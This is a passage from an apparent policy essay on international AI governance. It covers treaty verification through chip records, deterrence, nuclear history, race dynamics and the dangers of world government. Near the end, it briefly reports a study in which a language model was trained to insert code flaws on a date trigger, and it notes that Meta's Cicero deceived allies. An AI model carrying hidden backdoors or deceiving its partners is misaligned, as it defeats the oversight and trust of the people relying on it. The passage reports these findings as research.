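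The American statement on the deal, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "Super Intelligence" incidents because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese statement refers to AI incidents. Neither government said in its announcement what would count as an incident. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating. The US Treasury secretary said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

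Some of the pressure for more international arrangements comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The government could support this despite its dislike of global regulators, because two rival states would need such tools as much as a UN agency would.

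### How inspectors could check an AI treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would check the model, its protection against theft and how the developer manages risk. An international network of AI institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

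Inspectors would first have to know which training runs the treaty covers. Published proposals set the limit anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the choice makes an enormous difference to the work. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The number of chip-days needed to reach 10²⁵ is therefore

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000,

or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. At 10²¹, a single chip would reach the limit in the same time. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centres under the higher limit, but would have to keep track of almost every advanced chip under the lower one.

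The limit would also have to fall as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would therefore revise the limit every year, and others every few months.

AI chips are easiest to find at the factory, because very few companies can make them. An agency could register each chip there and follow its sale. Large data centres also show up in satellite images and electricity use, but the images don't show what the computers inside are doing.

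Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of the training. Inspectors would later check that the fingerprints matched the declared work. They would need to look at only a sample of chips. If a secret run used a share f of the registered chips, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n is

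1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Checking a sample of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing a run that used 1 per cent of the chips. The calculation assumes that nobody can forge the fingerprints and that every chip is on the register. Control of the factories matters because a hidden stock of chips would defeat the checks.

Judging whether a declared model is safe is harder than finding it. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a test can change the result, and that Britain's AI institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer questions about making a biological weapon is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can answer them might still be unable to help a beginner make such a weapon.

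The treaty therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. An unclear result stops developers' work if they must show that a model is safe, but not if inspectors must show that it is dangerous.

The last step is to confirm a pause. The same chip records would show whether training had stopped, but not whether someone had copied the unfinished model to unregistered computers, so the auditors would also check security against theft.

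These steps all require access, technical staff and the cooperation of the countries that make chips, but none strictly requires the General Assembly or the Security Council.

### Four ways to manage without the UN

If AI safety does not depend on the UN-centred order, some other arrangement has to supply trust, verification and enforcement.

| Arrangement | Trust needed | Verification | Enforcement | After a wider collapse |
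|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal between leading powers | Enough to trade limits | Chip records, satellites and inspections | Each can resume if the other cheats | Could survive if the two still talk |
| Club of allies | High among members | Shared audits | Loss of markets, chips or equipment | Could survive if the allies stay united |
| Threat of sabotage | Very little | Spying | Cyberattacks or bombing | Would survive, but with more risk of war |
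| One dominant project | High, from everyone outside it | Oversight by its own government or members | Its technical lead | A national project could survive, a shared one probably not |

Rivals can make a deal without a world body. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting strategic missiles in 1972, while they backed opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Each used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. An AI deal would need more intrusive checks, because satellites cannot show what a chip is computing. It would also need the cooperation of other governments, since the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. Such an agreement could survive the collapse of the UN, but it would not survive a wider collapse that began with a confrontation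 over Taiwan.

A club of allies could start with the countries that already want rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) describes one version, in which an international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Members could then refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries AI chips. The ozone treaty used trade restrictions in a similar way.

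Western leaders are already discussing a looser arrangement. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them.

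The club's weakness is that it would probably not include the United States or China. Without them, it could not inspect most leading developers, and it would have to use its markets and equipment as leverage against much stronger countries. The Netherlands, for example, could in principle stop exporting its chip-making machines to both, but it relies on the United States for its defence. A breakdown of world trade would also weaken the club, because its main penalty works only on countries that still have trade to lose.

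In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose an approach that relies on much less trust. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner control over everyone else, or to escape human control. Sabotage might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on a training run and end with bombing data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. They also recommend ways to keep it stable, such as making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres far from cities.

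The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weak point. Suppose a secret project would gain G if it succeeded and lose K if rivals stopped it, and let d be the chance that they detect and stop it in time. The project is worth trying if (1 − d) × G is greater than d × K, so deterrence requires

d > G/(G + K).

If the prize is worth ten times the loss from a ruined data centre, rivals need a better than 91 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter it. Nuclear deterrence can work with far less certainty because the threatened loss is the destruction of a country. Threatening a wider war over an AI project would also raise the threatened loss, but it would make a mistaken accusation much more dangerous.

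Good information would therefore be more valuable under this arrangement. Sabotage can also destroy information. For example, international inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing in 2025. States can spy and attack without institutions, so the threat of sabotage would survive the collapse of global governance, but the channels that might stop a false alarm from becoming a war would be less likely to survive.

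A single dominant project, either national or shared between countries, would avoid the race between developers. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would allow the most powerful models only in a joint international laboratory. Such a laboratory would need a treaty, stable funding and agreement on who controls the results, which are all hard to maintain while other institutions are failing. A national project would need none of these, but rivals would have little reason to believe its promises to share the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to spy on, copy or attack such a project.

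### The Baruch Plan as a test

The early history of nuclear weapons tested several of these ideas. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many of its officials and scientists wanted international control before other countries built them. An official American report of March 1946 rejected a system based on inspections alone, because inspectors would struggle to tell peaceful work from military work in state-run plants. It recommended that an international authority own or manage the dangerous stages, from uranium mining onwards. Any such plant outside the authority would then be a violation in itself. A joint AI laboratory would simplify inspection in the same way, because no other laboratory would be allowed to train models above the limit.

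Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented a version of the plan to a UN commission in June 1946. He added that violators must be punished and that no great power could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban first and existing bombs destroyed within three months. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

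Each side's plan put the larger risk on the other. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. The commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

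Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that this support may be weak and cynical. They also concluded that secrecy probably did harm and that governments improvised more than they followed a grand strategy. The appeals and declarations of 2026 fit the first finding well. That is a reason not to treat a long list of signatures as evidence that a binding treaty is close.

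The failure gives little support to the idea that a strong UN would be enough. Both powers belonged to the new organisation, but the plan still failed because they did not trust each other. The American monopoly did not persuade the Soviet government to accept controls either, and it lasted only four years, partly because spies had passed American designs to the Soviet Union.

AI could be easier to control than nuclear weapons because chip factories are fewer and more conspicuous than uranium deposits. But it could also be harder, because private companies lead the work, businesses already depend on it, and a thief can copy a finished model but not a bomb. The problem of who goes first would be much the same. A country that was ahead would want inspections before it slowed down, and a country that was behind would want the leader to slow down before opening its own data centres. Small exchanges,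 such as one inspected site for another, could make each step less risky.

Nuclear controls eventually came from both superpower agreements and a wider institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and American and Soviet negotiators drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. The agency's inspectors could then enter plants in many countries that would not have admitted American or Soviet officials on their own. For AI, two governments could likewise make the first deal, and a broader body could apply it as more countries became able to build dangerous systems. The UN's collapse would not prevent the first deal, but it would make applying it more widely much harder. The agency was created eleven years after Baruch's speech, and governments may have less time to act on AI.

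## How could advanced AI weaken or strengthen global governance?

AI systems are improving much faster than governments usually write treaties. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track this progress for METR with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Over m months it therefore grows by a factor of

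2^(m/3.6),

or about ten in a year. The table applies that rate to the time some past rules took.

| Rule | Period counted | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on early notice of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl to entry into force, 1986 | 6 months | 3 times |
| New START | Start of talks to entry into force, 2009–2011 | 21 months | 60 times |
| WHO pandemic agreement | Decision to negotiate to adoption, 2021–2025 | 41 months | 2,700 times |
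| EU powers over the largest AI models | Proposal to first enforcement, 2021–2026 | 63 months | 200,000 times |

The last column is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend could continue for five years. But a technology can change a lot during negotiations. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021, for example, had no special rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them midway.

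Errors in METR's time horizon figures would not give diplomats much more time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the present rate they grow by that factor in just over four months.

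How much AI helps depends on the type of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Diplomacy also depends on judgement, and its results can't be checked against a known correct answer. AI may therefore speed up the development of dangerous systems before it can do much to speed up negotiations about them.

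Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "capability–control gap" for the difference between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. They caution that a widening gap does not prove that control is already inadequate. Some treaties can also adapt quickly. For example, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them about six months later without new ratification.

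*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that inconsistent rules have survived partly because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error, and that advanced AI would remove this margin. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that an institution could fail without getting any worse at its job.

### Why a declining state might fight

Rapid AI progress could also shift power between states too quickly for them to bargain over it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight, since war is destructive and both sides would be better off agreeing to its likely result without fighting. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is about to fall behind cannot rely on promises from a rival that will soon be stronger. Robert Powell later showed that this can cause war even if each side knows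 everything about the other, if the shift in power is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

Suppose two states divide stakes worth 1.0 in each of ten periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes everything for all ten, and the war leaves each side 0.1 a period worse off. One state is declining and has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period to it, or 5.0 in all.

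If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 30 per cent from the second period on. The rising state could then gain 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a period by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves at most 0.4 for the declining state. Even if the rising state gives up everything in the first period, peace is worth no more to its rival than

1.0 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6.

So the declining state fights, although a deal could leave both sides better off. If the declining state received 0.5 in each later period, peace would be worth 5.5 to it and 4.5 to the rising state, which can expect 3.0 from war. But the rising state would have a reason to break the deal in the second period, and the declining state knows this.

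| Fall in chance of winning | Cost of war to each side, per period | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Peace |
| 30 points | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 | War |
| 30 points | 0.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | Peace |
| 50 points | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | War |

A slower shift is also safer. If the 30-point fall came in six steps of 5 points, one per period, the best peace would be worth 6.8 to the declining state, so it would not fight. The rising state could keep making concessions while its rival was still strong enough to demand them.

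### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons greatly increase the losses from war. In this example, no shift in power would make fighting worthwhile if each side lost more than about 0.26 a period from war. But the danger returns if AI would later let the rising state win without any losses, for instance by disabling its rival's nuclear weapons. The declining state would then expect nothing after the first period, so peace would be worth only 1.0 to it. Fighting would leave it with 2.0 even after losses of 0.4 a period, so it would fight.

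Fearon himself doubts that AI could do this. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, no matter how good the attacker's AI is. Such a country could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's territory if missile defences improved. A disarming strike would need a huge number of things to go right the first time, and nobody could test it in advance.

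Delaney applies Fearon's 1995 theory in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider the probability of war low in absolute terms in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

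Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the technical facts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, making them less likely to attack a rival over it. But if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Uncertainty can also prevent war. In the version where war costs 0.4, suppose the declining state is unsure whether its rival will gain the advantage, and could keep all the stakes if the rival does not. It then fights only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that the rival will. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) builds on this kind of uncertainty. It argues that the United States might not have to convince its adversaries completely that it would never use AI to threaten their survival,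 but only reassure them enough that they did not attack before the balance of power changed again.

Even this limited reassurance is hard to give. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Its leaders may also change, or want different things once they have overwhelming power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest see more hope in combining measures, such as limits on what the AI systems can do and changes to who may order their use, but some of their strongest options depend on technology that does not exist.

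### Governments that need people less

AI could weaken institutions without any war or sudden shift in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them, and that AI could reduce this dependence.

Governments need taxes, so they have a reason to educate people and help them earn a living. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could get their revenue from the profits those systems generate. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or side with a revolt, whereas automated forces might do neither. People also write, interpret and apply the law, so officials can use discretion when a rule would cause harm. AI could take over much of this work and produce laws too complex for most citizens to understand.

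Competition would encourage states to replace people with AI in defence and administration, because those that didn't might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which public services improve and elections continue, but citizens have less and less influence. In the extreme outcome, the state no longer serves human interests at all. Remedies can backfire too, because a government that supports people who have lost their jobs to AI gains economic power over them.

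Public pressure sometimes leads to treaties. In the 1950s and early 1960s, public alarm about radioactive fallout helped persuade governments to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A government that needed its citizens less because of AI could ignore such alarm more easily.

The argument could also apply to relations between countries. A state that used AI to replace foreign workers, services and expertise would lose less by leaving an agreement. So far, though, AI has increased dependence on the few countries that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them.

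The main historical evidence comes from countries that live on oil money instead of taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as examples of governments that depend less on their people. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and Haber and Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Institutions that are already strong may survive a change in the government's source of revenue.

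*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out another weakness in accounts of gradual disempowerment, which is that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If institutions decayed badly enough to disrupt electricity, investment or the supply of chips, AI progress would probably slow. A smooth decline is therefore less certain, but a long one is still possible, because power stations and chip factories can keep running under governments that ignore their citizens. The debate about over-strong global governance covers whether such a government could make its power worldwide and permanent.

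### Decisions at machine speed

Military AI could leave less time for diplomacy to stop a war. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and cause great harm before people understand what is happening. He takes the name from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out close to $1 trillion in American share values within minutes. Most of the value returned the same day and exchanges cancelled some of the trades, but a missile strike cannot be reversed.

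Human delay has prevented disaster before. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. An automated system might have rejected the warning for the same reason, but only if its designers had thought to include that check.

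Crews can also trust automation too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified at least one of the aircraft as a missile, and the crews had only seconds to question it.

Experiments with language models are another reason for caution. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run the governments of eight imaginary countries, and all five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. These results suggest that leaders should not rely on such models for advice without much more testing. They are weak evidence of how often real crises would escalate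 this far, because a model has nothing at stake in a game and may respond as if it were fiction.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not provide for inspections or specify how much AI may influence the warnings and advice leaders receive. Rules on AI in conventional weapons are less developed. The Global Challenges Foundation describes an arms race in autonomous weapons and considers a binding agreement urgent and difficult.

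### Disputed evidence

Treaties work better when governments can agree on what has happened. In October 1962 the American ambassador showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and the Soviet ambassador suggested that they were fakes. AI makes that defence more plausible, because anyone can now produce convincing fake images. A state could dismiss real evidence that it broke a treaty, or fabricate evidence against another state as a pretext for its own actions.

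The best experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling scandals misinformation are somewhat reassuring. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested more than 15,000 Americans and found that politicians could regain support this way when people had only read about the scandal, but the tactic mostly failed when there was a video. The researchers ran these tests before AI video became realistic and common, so video may offer less protection now.

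Fearon thinks AI will help individuals and small groups run campaigns that spread distrust, which makes it harder for societies to act together, including on AI itself. He expects this to be among AI's most worrying effects on security. He also fears that AI will put biological and chemical weapons within reach of individuals and small groups.

### Development, displacement and destruction of law

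The legal scholar Matthijs Maas distinguishes three effects AI could have on international law. He explains in *International Law Does Not Compute* that technology can change law directly, by making new things or actions possible, or indirectly, by changing what states want and value.

Development means that lawyers adapt old rules or write new ones, as they did when aircraft began to cross borders. For AI, they might have to decide which state is responsible when an autonomous agent attacks a foreign company. Development is the least disruptive effect, although it can be slow.

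Displacement changes how law operates. A fisheries agency might use software to detect illegal fishing and suspend licences automatically, without a hearing. States might also settle disputes using computer predictions instead of going to court. Such methods could make law faster and cheaper, but they could also leave nobody to explain or correct a decision. In *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021), Maas asks how such automation could help or harm the legal order as a whole.

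Technology can destroy international rules by making them so attractive to break that states stop following them. A 1936 agreement required submarine crews to put the people on a merchant ship in a place of safety before sinking it, which could expose the submarine to attack. Germany and the United States both abandoned the rule during the Second World War. If an autonomous weapon worked much better without human approval, a rule requiring that approval could fail in the same way.

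The three effects can occur together, and destruction does not have to be total or permanent. In the submarine case, most other laws of the sea survived the war, and states have greatly expanded them since.

### Better monitoring of treaties

AI can already help detect treaty violations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of sensors that pick up underground explosions, although the treaty has never come into force. The main difficulty is recognising an explosion among thousands of earthquakes and other tremors. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) built a system that calculates which set of events would best explain the sensors' signals. It missed around 60 per cent fewer events than the automatic system in use at the time, and found some that human analysts had overlooked.

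Park and colleagues (2020) looked for ships that avoid public tracking. They combined several kinds of satellite data and trained a neural network to recognise pairs of trawlers working together. They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing in North Korean waters in 2017 and about 700 in 2018. UN sanctions banned North Korea from selling fishing rights, so the boats were either fishing illegally or breaking the sanctions.

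Detecting a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites and AI to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and alerts the governments and companies concerned. In 2024 it reported that they had responded to about 1 per cent of its alerts, and the figure rose to 12 per cent the following year.

AI could also make inspections less intrusive. An AI inspector could examine a rival's secret records, report only whether the rival had complied with a treaty, and then be erased. This would make it easier to check a developer's precautions without revealing its progress. Brundage also proposes accounting for how countries use their computing power until the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", is small enough to tolerate.

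Rival states have not tried such an inspector on a sensitive site, and they would have good reasons to distrust one. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A state that supplied an inspector could hide a similar behaviour in it. Cheats could also use AI, for example to search a treaty for loopholes or to produce false records.

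### Help with negotiation and forecasting

Research by Google DeepMind shows that AI can help people agree. Tessler and colleagues (2024) asked small groups in Britain to give their views on divisive political questions. A language model then drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, and revised it using their criticisms. In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

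This is a modest advantage in an easy setting, where the participants had no armies to protect and little reason to hide what they wanted. Cicero, an AI system from Meta, played the board game Diplomacy, which is closer to real bargaining because players make private deals and may break them. It finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Its developers tried to make it honest, but other researchers later documented cases where it deceived its allies. A system like this might help one government win a negotiation without making an agreement more likely.

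AI forecasting could give governments earlier warning of famine, disease or war. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the predictions of 12 language models, now old, on 31 questions and found them about as accurate as those of 925 human forecasters. But ordinary forecasting contests cover frequent kinds of events whose outcomes are known within months. Fearon points out that there is no real test data for wars between great powers, so it would be very hard to tell whether AI had made forecasts of them better or merely more persuasive.

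Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon and Brundage, is more hopeful. She thinks wars often begin because rivals misread each other, and proposes that they use advanced AI to simulate how each side might interpret a blockade or military exercise. Governments and companies would keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them. Kreps also argues that fast, visible progress would be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do.

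Kreps's case for openness fits the missile-gap error of the Cold War, but her case for speed is weaker because faster progress makes shifts in power more abrupt, which in the worked example can turn peace into war. She acknowledges that even shared systems could reinforce mistaken assumptions if leaders treat the results as neutral truth. No rival governments have yet tested her proposal in a crisis.

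### Who would control the tools

A few American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, and only some countries have good satellites. If one country or its companies supplied the tools for monitoring a treaty, other members would have to worry about hidden bias, spying, or a sudden loss of access during a dispute. Rich countries might also be able to check on poorer ones that could not check on them in return.

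The network that detects nuclear tests is a better example to follow. All member states pay for it and can obtain its data, so a government that distrusts the official analysis can run its own. The organisation that runs the network reports what the sensors detect, and each government decides whether the event was a nuclear test. An AI version could use a model that anyone can download and examine, and each side could test it before use. This would stop a single supplier from controlling both the evidence and its interpretation, though it would not remove every hidden flaw.

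Such an arrangement needs a budget, technical staff and members who will share data. It may therefore be much easier to use AI to strengthen institutions that still function than to revive those that have stopped.

### The loop between racing and weaker institutions

The race to build advanced AI and the decline of institutions could reinforce each other. When institutions weaken, states have less reason to believe rivals will hold back, so they race harder. Racing states keep more secrets, restrict trade and avoid rules that might slow them down, which weakens institutions further.

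A loop of this kind does not have to run out of control. Let a be the extra racing that follows one unit of institutional decline, and b the further decline that follows one unit of racing. An initial decline of 1 then grows to

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab),

as long as ab is less than 1. If a and b are both 0.5, the total decline is about 1.3. If both are 0.9, it is about 5.3. If ab is 1 or more, the decline continues until something outside the loop stops it. Nobody has measured a or b, but the formula shows that weakening either link would help.

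There is some evidence for both links. In 2025, according to Brundage, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. A binding common standard would have made such clauses less necessary. In the other direction, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly to slow its military use of AI. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the United States holds that the WTO cannot judge matters of national security. Fear of Chinese influence is also part of why the United States refuses to accept global governance of AI.

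Most of the recent damage to international institutions has causes other than AI. The 2019 breakdown of the WTO's appeals body, the disputes over UN dues, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine have little to do with it. Rivalry between the United States and China could also be driving both the AI race and the decline of institutions, so the two could worsen together even if neither affected the other. A feedback loop between them is plausible and may have begun, but its effect so far looks small.

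Several proposals aim to make international competition over advanced AI less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. A country that could withstand falling behind would have less reason to panic. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint over threats to attack rival projects, because the signs of danger would be so ambiguous that such threats might leave both sides in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

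Shared danger could also change the incentives to race. Root's (2026) game-theoretic study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation may become possible once models of the race include risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but that this is also when the risks of war and loss of control are highest.

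### When a shock brings states together

An accident could make leaders take this shared danger seriously. Chernobyl led to two treaties within months, but conditions were favourable. The Soviet Union had an interest in repairing its reputation, and nobody thought the explosion was an attack. Negotiators could also work from guidelines on reporting accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

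The Hugging Face attack was a much smaller shock. The US–China incident channel and the Paris Declaration both followed within four months. The timing suggests that the attack helped bring them about, although diplomats were already discussing AI before it.

Shocks can also drive states apart. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other for the outbreak, and the United States gave notice of its first withdrawal from the WHO in July 2020. A serious AI accident could divide states too if the one it harmed mistook it for an attack. A working channel for governments to communicate about incidents could make that mistake less likely, and a treaty already in draft would let them act while they were still alarmed. Both must be in place before the accident, so institutional decay now reduces the chance that a future shock would lead to cooperation.

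## Could strong global governance be the greater danger?

An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also prevent its own removal. The 2015 list of twelve risks included harmful governance for this reason. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argued that people who want world government as protection against catastrophe may bring about a worse one.

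### Caplan's argument

Totalitarian governments try to control almost every part of life and tolerate no opposition. Caplan, writing for the economics website Econlib (2005), pointed out that the main ones did not last long. Hitler's regime was in power for less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky.

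Caplan's answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it. The regime could raise future leaders in isolation, but it would then fall dangerously behind freer countries. If it lets them learn from those countries, they may lose their faith. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no richer neighbour to copy and no foreign army to fear, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Caplan therefore saw two main dangers: technology that solves the succession problem, and movement towards world government.

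He gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. In the same chapter he lowered the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He acknowledged that all these figures are guesses. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for uniting the world, but told readers of Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

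The history Caplan relies on covers only a few regimes, and North Korea doesn't fit it well. Its government has lasted since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice, despite bordering a rich democracy that speaks the same language. Isolation has kept the country poor, and it has had Chinese support. Its survival suggests that outside rivals restrain such regimes less than Caplan thought, but also that a regime can solve the succession problem without new technology.

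### The case for many centres of power

When one state among many goes wrong, the others limit the damage. Its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, until the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues mainly that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". It adds that democratic control would be weaker, because voters would know even less about a world government than they do about their own governments.

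The same competition also produces arms races and wars. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) complained that people who study catastrophe talk about the risks of government but forget those of anarchy.

The economist Robin Hanson worries more that a world government would decay than that it would be cruel. In *Will World Government Rot?* he notes that industries with many firms keep innovating, while large software systems, legal codes and empires tend to decay. Each change to a program ties more of its parts together, which makes the next change harder, until somebody discards the program and writes a new one. A worldwide system of rules would have no replacement ready. Hanson also cites Scheffer and colleagues (2023), who found that premodern states became more likely to end as they aged.

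Hanson thinks part of this danger has already arrived without a world government. In *The World Forager Elite*, he argues that regulators everywhere copy each other because they get more blame for a failure if they acted differently from the rest. His examples include rules on aircraft and human cloning, and the sudden worldwide adoption of lockdowns in 2020. If every country makes the same choice, nobody learns whether a different one would have worked better.

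Countries still adopt different policies, though. Sweden avoided a full lockdown in 2020. Britain deliberately infected volunteers with the COVID-19 virus in 2021, though Hanson had described such trials as rejected everywhere. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. To the extent that Hanson is right about copying, a weaker UN would not help much, because the pressure comes from reputation rather than treaties.

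Caplan's and Hanson's fears also conflict, because a government that rots will probably fall, whereas the one Caplan fears lasts for a thousand years. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson accepts that a world government of any existing type would probably not last long. He is more afraid of a competent one with bad goals, which might come from "futarchy", his proposed system in which people choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy given the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might suppress every rival while humanity, though comfortable, shrank towards extinction.

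### How AI could make a dictatorship last

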